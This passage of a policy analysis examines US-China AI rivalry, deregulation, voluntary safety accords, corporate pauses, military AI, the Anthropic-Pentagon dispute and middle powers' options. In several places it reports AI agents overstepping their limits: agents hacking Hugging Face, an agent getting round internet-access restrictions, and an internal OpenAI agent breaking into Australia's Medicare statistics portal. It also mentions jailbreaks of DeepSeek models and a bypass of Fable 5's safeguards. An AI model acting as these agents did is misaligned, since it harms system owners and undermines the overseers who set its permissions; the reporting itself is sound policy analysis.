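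The last reading is that the governments themselves began to race in 2025 or 2026. Its supporters can point to the American action plan, Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, China's "extraordinary measures" and the warning from American security agencies. The two governments' language has hardened, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Before the September summit Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic, but his administration uses that phrase for AI in general, not specifically for ASI. He also calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, so he is probably not organising his policy around reaching superintelligence first.

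Different readings fit different parts of the competition. The two countries are racing each other in chips, where each government has made its own companies accept losses because of the other since well before 2025. They are also competing in military AI. For ASI, the second reading fits best so far, and there is little evidence that the Chinese government has entered that race, which is the one American advocates of racing most fear losing.

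### What would tell them apart

A government that decided to race to ASI would have to do things that neither has visibly done.

| Evidence | What a government race to ASI would probably involve | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The state orders laboratories to stop publishing research and releasing models | The State Council encourages companies to release models openly |
| Control of compute | The state takes chips from other users for one training project | China plans a national network to share computing power among many users |
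| Crash programme | Public money, a deadline and priority over other needs | The Genesis Mission aims at scientific research, and China's plan only "explores" AGI |
| Chip trade | The leader sells none and the laggard buys all it can | Washington licenses some sales, and Beijing favours Chinese chips |

Control of compute is the most useful of these signs, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide. The State Council wants a national network that makes computing power "accessible to all" and better matches supply with demand. This would spread chips across many users, whereas a crash programme would need to concentrate them. If officials started taking capacity from Alibaba's paying customers and giving it to a single laboratory, that would be strong evidence of a change. The national network would make such a transfer easier to carry out.

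Secrecy is harder to interpret. American companies keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, and a Chinese company might stop releasing its models openly to charge for them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That could be an early sign of a secret programme, but a government worried about losing talent or trade secrets would do the same.

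Which of the first two readings is right depends mostly on how companies use their chips. A company interested in adoption would use most of them to answer customers' requests, while one racing to ASI would keep a large share for training and experiments. Outsiders can rarely see the split, and the same data centre can do both kinds of work. They would learn more from what companies gave up, for example if Alibaba kept turning customers away to train larger models, or if investors kept paying for training runs that no expected sales could justify.

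A state programme might also begin as an addition to what companies already do, with a few extra government contracts and some officials working inside the companies. In 1942, Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and their competitors all stopped releasing models within a few months of each other, business strategy would be a poor explanation, and American officials would have much better grounds than they have now for saying that China was racing.

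## Whether rivalry between states has weakened safety

Governments can make AI less safe by competing, even if they are not racing to superintelligence. They may refuse to regulate developers for fear of slowing them down, or press them to release models without proper testing. They may keep safety findings secret, stop their scientists from working with a rival's, or give AI to their armed forces before it is reliable.

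Rivalry between states has weakened safety only where people would have been more careful without a foreign rival. Examples of skipped tests or weak regulation are not enough to show this, because companies also skip tests to beat each other, and some politicians dislike regulation whatever China does. Nobody can directly observe what people would have done without a rival, so the best evidence is the reasons they gave and what they did when those reasons didn't apply.

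### Whether lighter rules buy security

Many officials believe that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure. It would do so only if safety rules slowed developers enough to matter, the speed gained by removing them produced a lasting lead, and being first added more to security than hasty deployment took away.

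Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is how quickly the gap between the best American and Chinese models closed.

| Test | American lead at the start | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 to February 2025 | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| MMLU, end of 2023 to end of 2024 | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH, end of 2023 to end of 2024 | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |

The gap closed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to knowledge spreading quickly because researchers change jobs, developers release many models openly and computing becomes cheaper.

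These figures probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which the best models were close to the highest practical score by the end of 2024, which left little room for a large gap. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to skill at hacking or research. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lag is a better measure. It supports Abiri's point that ordinary leads are short, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of months could be decisive once AI begins to improve itself.

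Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty about who is liable for harm. Much of the research on how rules affect competitiveness concerns environmental regulation, and a review that Abiri cites found that the effects were generally small. But a factory can usually keep producing while it fits a filter, whereas a compulsory six-month test could delay an AI model by six months. The comparison with environmental regulation therefore works better for rules that make AI companies publish safety plans or report accidents.

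Abiri's best argument is that a lead in AI does not protect against every threat. An American lead over China would not stop a terrorist from using an American model to help make a biological weapon. A law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA might, and it would work just as well if the model were Chinese. Such a law places almost no burden on AI developers, so giving it up would not speed up American AI development.

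### Rules refused because of China

American politicians have often cited China as a reason not to regulate AI. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by Abiri, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

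In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge US states' AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports that Trump opposed "globalist" regulation in a November 2026 speech to Asian and Pacific leaders, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports the word as "robust", which would cover domestic rules too.

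Rivalry with China doesn't explain all of this resistance. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. In a letter to the state's Senate majority leader, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes one sentence of the letter, which doesn't mention China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for overriding state laws on economic grounds. It estimates that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

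The administration accepts binding rules on the AI industry when they are aimed at China. Days before Trump's November speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in five countries. Rivalry has therefore encouraged rules that slow China down and discouraged those that might slow American developers.

Abiri sees a milder version of the same pattern in China. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering a service, but kept security assessments and the demand that content reflect "core socialist values". Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, because China's policy debates are secret. The government may have dropped the requirement simply because it wanted a successful AI industry.

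### A voluntary accord and compulsory state laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety measures that companies agree to adopt. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

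- Companies monitor their models during training and use, and make sure that the models don't hack other systems.
- A team inside each company checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The administration asked for outside audits, which suggests it doesn't object to every possible delay. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

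At least one of the companies that signed would accept stricter terms. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a November essay, called for mandatory risk assessments and audits, and for limits on developing or deploying advanced models that fail safety requirements. The White House therefore can't blame the accord's weakness entirely on what the industry would tolerate.

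Some US states have gone further than the federal government. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after an industry association asked for a veto. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

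Congress may follow the states. In September Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would originally have barred states from imposing their own rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but later that month one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Major safety legislation now looks more likely, although Trump could veto it.

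U.S. state lawmakers face the same Chinese rival as the president, yet many of them chose to regulate AI. Their laws are limited evidence that safety can survive rivalry, because publishing a plan takes a company much less time than delaying a model. Fear of China has not prevented regulation in the United States, but it has probably helped keep federal safety rules voluntary.

### Testing, secrecy and research

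The evidence on testing points mainly to rivalry between companies. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, all of them American. The report agrees with Brundage's account of shorter testing, described earlier, and neither account shows that a government asked anyone to hurry.

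Companies have also become more secretive for commercial reasons. In the same month the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some of its papers on generative AI by six months so that competitors could not use them. Such delays can hold back safety findings along with commercial secrets. Fear of Chinese theft gives companies another reason for secrecy, but there is little sign that either government has ordered laboratories to hide safety research.

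Rivalry between states has done more to limit cooperation between scientists. When the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, Washington restricted it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The restriction was a response to China, and no company stood to gain much from it. It doesn't stop American and Chinese researchers from reading each other's papers or meeting at conferences, so it has probably prevented some joint safety research projects but not most of the exchange of ideas.

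### The pauses of 2026

Leading American companies slowed down in 2026, so rivalry does not make restraint impossible. In August, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got round limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

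Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers signed a statement endorsing a coordinated slowdown. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind also said they supported one.

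The companies paused mostly after their own systems did something alarming, and without waiting for China. The known pauses were short compared with the American lead. With a seven-month lead, the United States could spend five months on testing and keep two in reserve, and five months is about ten times the length of OpenAI's August pause. These events show that companies can pause briefly without losing the lead, but not that they would accept a pause long enough for China to catch up.

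### Companies or countries

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

American competitors matter most here. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory, and wants to stay at least two months ahead of its competitors. It could pause for five months before the Chinese laboratory became a concern, but its lead over OpenAI is already too short to allow any pause. Anthropic would therefore have the same reason to weaken its promise even without Chinese competition.

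Anthropic later showed more restraint than its policy required, pausing some work in the summer and delaying the main training of its next model. But other companies can't base their plans on restraint that Anthropic has not promised, and an employee who thinks the company should stop can no longer point to a rule that requires it to.

Washington could keep competition between American companies from weakening safety by setting the same rules for all of them. The companies would find it hard to agree on such rules themselves, partly because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back products. When the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a coordinated slowdown, Trump answered that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

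Competition between companies therefore explains most of the daily pressure to hurry, and competition between states is the government's main public argument for not relieving it. The administration may have other reasons, since it has opposed many kinds of regulation unrelated to China. The executives also risk little by voicing support as long as they expect the government to refuse. A law that bound all their companies would test both the president's reason and the executives'.

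### Speed and human judgement in war

States have a more direct reason to take risks with military AI, because a slow decision can lose a battle. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". Scharre quotes him in the interview with Rodriguez to explain how armed forces could end up automating decisions they would prefer to leave to people.

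A military can lose human judgement without deciding to remove it. Suppose officers have ten minutes to respond to a possible attack and spend eight of them checking a computer's advice. If the enemy's faster systems leave them only three minutes, they must either ignore the advice or check it much less carefully. After the computer has been right many times, they may stop looking for mistakes, and then their approval is still required but no longer protects anyone from an error.

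Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their adversaries. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless they have clear rules about which decisions people must make.

Automation is already normal where people can't react in time. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Scharre expects machine-controlled fighting to spread eventually from missile defence to whole battlefronts, though most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots.

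Scharre is also deeply concerned about automation in the systems that control nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and treated the report as a false alarm. Nobody knows what an AI would have done. Developers can't train an AI on real surprise nuclear attacks, because there have been none, and AI often performs badly in situations unlike those in its training data.

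Bad data can also make a system's output wrong. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the chance of an American surprise attack. Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to produce reports, so they gave the system false information.

A state that is falling behind might be the most willing to take these risks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. An adversary might also trick the AI. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could sometimes decide more rationally than people, which is an advantage if the decision would otherwise fall to a frightened officer with only minutes to act.

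The best recent evidence of people exercising less judgement over military AI comes from a war without an AI race. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by a system called Lavender before approving a strike. Its sources were unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli army disputed the report. Hamas had no comparable AI, so if the report is accurate, the officers were hurried because the army wanted to strike many targets quickly.

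The evidence is weaker that rivalry between major powers has had the same effect. The American and Chinese militaries both want to make decisions faster, but Liao says analysts still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. The danger is plausible enough that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed people must stay involved in military decisions, but nobody has shown that the rivalry has already caused a disaster.

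### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fell out over how armed forces may use AI. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was the first AI laboratory to work on the Pentagon's classified networks. In January 2026, US forces reportedly used its model Claude in an operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how they had used it, which led some officials to worry about future limits, according to TechTarget's *The ethical implications of Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon*.

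The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, while the Pentagon said that a private company could not dictate how the government uses technology for national security. After the talks failed in late February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

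The government used two different laws to do this. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation against a critic, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic objected to a possible military operation. The court found it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, even if Anthropic meant no harm.

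Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Anthropic and the Pentagon both say they want reliable AI, but Anthropic fears a model that kills the wrong people, while the Pentagon fears one that refuses an order. A refusal could be a fault in one situation and a safeguard in another. Katzke and Futerman wanted a future ASI to be able to refuse illegal orders, but the appeals ruling gives companies a financial reason not to build military AI that can do so.

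It's less clear that rivalry with China caused the dispute. The reported arguments were about who has authority over the technology, and the United States was fighting Iran at the time. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran even after the Pentagon had moved to exclude it. None of these reports shows that the Pentagon let Claude choose and attack targets without human involvement.

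Competition between companies weakened Anthropic's position. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. Altman said the department shared OpenAI's support for human oversight of weapons and its opposition to mass surveillance. If so, the agreement may have kept similar limits. Even if it did, the next company to insist on limits will know that the Pentagon can quickly find another supplier.

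### When competition makes AI safer

Rivalry sometimes gives a government a selfish reason to make technology safer. If an American power company uses AI to find and repair a flaw in its software, Chinese hackers can no longer exploit that flaw, whether or not Chinese companies repair theirs. If the company also reports the flaw to the software's maker, the maker can repair it for everyone who uses the program.

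Searching for software flaws becomes dangerous if a government keeps the flaws it finds secret. The US National Security Agency kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows so that it could use the flaw against others. In 2017 hackers leaked the agency's tool for doing this, and attackers used it to spread a program called WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. Rivalry with other states gave the agency a reason both to look for the flaw and to keep it secret.

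Protecting laboratories from foreign spies can also improve safety. A model that Chinese agents can't steal is also harder for criminals to steal, and the company that built it doesn't have to trust Beijing to get that benefit. But this protection doesn't stop the company from releasing the model before it is safe.

Competition over standards can improve safety if customers see the results. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The US government had an obvious interest in publishing an unflattering report about a Chinese company. But the report also gives DeepSeek a commercial reason to improve, and gives the Chinese government a reason to look for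 faults in American models. Such competition improves safety only if others can repeat the tests, because each government may test its own companies less strictly.

In these cases a country soon gains from its own precautions, even if its rival does nothing. Delaying a model's release by another two months is different, because the developer bears the cost immediately, while much of the benefit goes to other people or comes years later. Customers also can't see which tests a company skipped. A government could change these incentives by requiring every developer to publish its test results, or by making developers pay for the damage their models cause. Caution would then help a company win customers and avoid lawsuits, even while its government was competing with China.

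## What the race does to middle powers, and what they can do

The American and Chinese governments can set rules for the companies that build the most capable AI. Most other governments can't, because none of those companies is headquartered in their country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts none of these companies but whose market, regional influence or regulation still affects how they deploy their models. Germany, Japan and Australia fit this definition.

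Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called great-power politics "unconstrained" in his January 2026 Davos speech, *The Old Order is Not Coming Back*, but insisted that middle powers "aren't powerless". He also warned them against hoping "that compliance will buy safety". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* applied the warning to AI, noting that the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity.

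### Pressure to choose a supplier

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a limit of roughly 50,000 chips up to 2027 unless they accepted American security conditions. This middle tier included Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel, all friendly to the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

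The new administration instead built a group of partners called Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing power. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the group had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, among them Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, in which they promised to work together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

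China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it three weeks after joining Pax Silica. The country has signed an investment deal of up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025. "We don't want this binary choice," a former Kazakh diplomat said in the Associated Press article *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026).

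Washington wants countries to choose between its initiatives and competing ones. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter which said that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. By October the department was saying publicly that countries could not be trusted partners while taking part in initiatives that advanced "a competing vision".

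The draft letter does not mention China, so Washington could also apply it to a project that Europe and Japan set up for themselves. Brookings thinks this should worry Tokyo and Berlin more than the choice between the two superpowers. That seems right, because neither was likely to join the Chinese organisation anyway.

Many countries still use both American and Chinese AI technology. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's chips, and a Saudi company has built a platform on a Chinese open model. Singapore signed the November declaration and says it may join the Chinese organisation too. If it does, Washington will have to decide whether to punish a partner it needs.

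### Access that Washington can switch off

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

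Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order was a poor example of the United States using AI to coerce its allies, since American customers lost access too. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) argues that the government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Washington had spent almost four years extending such controls to slow China down, and in June it used them to cut off its allies, apparently without considering them.

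Foreign governments may find this harder to guard against than deliberate pressure. A state that fears punishment can avoid offending Washington, but doing so will not protect it from an order issued for unrelated reasons.

### Harm without a seat at the table

A week later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

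Australia learned of the breach late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited at least another 29 days before emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency that received the email took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office.

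A law requiring prompt notice could have removed most of the 29-day wait. It would not have helped during the first 54 days, before OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach, and the last nine days were Canberra's own delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting, which the government is considering.

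The breach is indirectly connected to rivalry with China. The US government leaves most decisions about testing to the companies, partly because it wants them to stay ahead, but nothing in the published record suggests that OpenAI ran this agent because of China. Australia was a founding member of Pax Silica, but this gave it no say over what an American company tested on the open internet. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that experts expected the breach to make Australia's planned AI laws tougher and add to tensions with Washington.

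### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits gave countries without frontier AI companies a chance to question those that had them. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration on catastrophic risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling dangerous models.

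Safety then became less prominent. France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" there, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, a White House official presented a programme there for exporting American AI, with financing through bodies such as the World Bank.

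Rivalry with China helps explain why American officials came to promote their country's technology. It explains less about the hosts, four middle powers that set their own agendas. India wanted developing countries to share the benefits of AI, and the Atlantic Council says that European politicians had turned from writing new rules to reviving slow economies. Governments that had chosen to talk about growth could return to safety, as several did after the incidents of 2026.

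### What their own models would cost

A country that fears losing access to foreign AI could build its own. The French company Mistral released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese models, according to the Associated Press. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so outperforming some of them doesn't put France at the frontier. Mistral also depends on Nvidia's chips and partly on Microsoft's money.

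South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, aims to build AI for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too would need American permission to grow.

Such models are still useful as insurance. If Washington repeated its June order, a ministry could move its ordinary office work to a domestic model, or to an already downloaded open-weight model that nobody could switch off. It would still lose the best tools for harder work, such as finding flaws in power-grid software. Keeping downloaded copies costs very little, so governments have no good reason to go without them.

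Matching the frontier would cost far more. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and some three million advanced chips. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview recorded in June, he says the cost would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
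|---|---|---|
| EU AI "gigafactories" | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money | First sites due around mid-2028 |
| Leicht's shared frontier project | $500 billion | Four years |
| Capital spending by five American technology companies | More than $700 billion | 2026 alone |
| Purchases by public bodies in the EU | About €2 trillion | Every year |

Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members he thinks most likely to join at short notice. They could afford it, but he doubts that any finance ministry would borrow so much for a model with no obvious customers.

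*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that pooled computing power would probably be enough to build a competitive model. It cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The European plans give some reason to doubt this, because the EU has described a gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 advanced chips, and even seven would hold less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's estimate.

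The United States could also break up the coalition. Leicht suggests it might offer one member, such as Britain, large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He wants members to commit most of their money and staff in advance, so that leaving would be expensive. He doesn't expect the project to happen.

Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj warns that setting the price so high could become an excuse for doing nothing. Middle powers can do a good deal for less than $500 billion. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea develop AI for hospitals, railways, power grids and other places where customers care who controls the system. Governments would commit part of their existing purchasing to it. If EU public bodies reserved 0.5% of their purchasing for such systems, suppliers would have €10 billion in orders a year, as much as the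 entire public contribution to the gigafactories.

Brookings uses two European projects to show how such cooperation succeeds or fails. Airbus had orders from airlines and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had working groups and standards but little capital and no single body responsible for a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

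### Chokepoints and the threat to switch

Middle powers control some things that American companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Leicht suggests that members of a frontier project could threaten to restrict these supplies if Washington refused to sell them chips.

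The threat would work too slowly in the Dutch case. Chip factories would keep running on the machines they already have, so a Dutch ban on selling new ones might take a year or more to hurt American AI companies, whereas Washington cut off foreign users in one evening in June. The ban would also hurt other middle powers first, because ASML's most important customers include factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Halting memory chip supplies would work faster, but South Korea relies on American troops for its defence and would think hard before doing so.

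Brookings advises middle powers against using these positions as weapons, because that would provoke the clash with Washington they should be trying to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint. That is sensible, but dependence restrains only governments that think about the other side before acting, and nobody seems to have done so in June.

A less hostile approach is to make American companies depend on the countries that host them. Leicht recommends letting the companies build data centres quickly, in return for a promise that customers in the host country can use any model on sale in the United States. They would then have investments to protect, and so a reason to lobby Washington. Speed may be worth more to them than subsidies, since a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).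 Forethought, a research group, also prefers access deals to national frontier projects.

Governments could also threaten to change suppliers. The Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that groups of countries such as India, France and Japan be ready to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricts access. The threat is believable for translation or customer service, where a cheap Chinese model may be good enough. It is much less believable for work that needs the best model, and Leicht expects the gap between open and closed models to grow.

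### Rules for a large market

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any middle power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order changes to it or take it off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

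Europe hopes that companies will follow its AI rules everywhere, as many did with its data protection law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites Christoph (2026), who argues that Europe can't assume this, because companies can more easily limit their compliance to Europe with AI rules than with data protection rules. For example, a company might release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, or release it there without some of its features.

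Some of the benefits would still spread. If Europe makes a company test whether its model can help someone build a weapon, the result applies in every country. But a company that gets a bad result could still sell the model outside Europe, unless other governments require the same. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) therefore proposes that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets.

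Market rules have two weaknesses. If a company refuses the conditions and leaves, the government that set them has cut its own citizens off from the company's models, which is what it feared Washington would do. The rules also work best on released products. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so a ban on selling unsafe models in Australia would not have stopped it. For such cases, governments need rules on incident reporting and on companies' internal testing, and help from the companies' home governments to enforce them.

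### The September call and the UN

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included Carney and the leaders of Germany, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of ability.

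The call is not binding and doesn't specify those levels. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). LaForge and Orr report that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October. One signatory, Kazakhstan, belongs to both supplier blocs.

Britain's absence may matter less than it seems. Its prime minister promised in his UN speech to lead on a global AI agreement, and Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In November, Britain agreed to exchange testing methods with Norway, which plans to put frontier AI safety first when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. The next AI summit will be in Geneva in June 2027.

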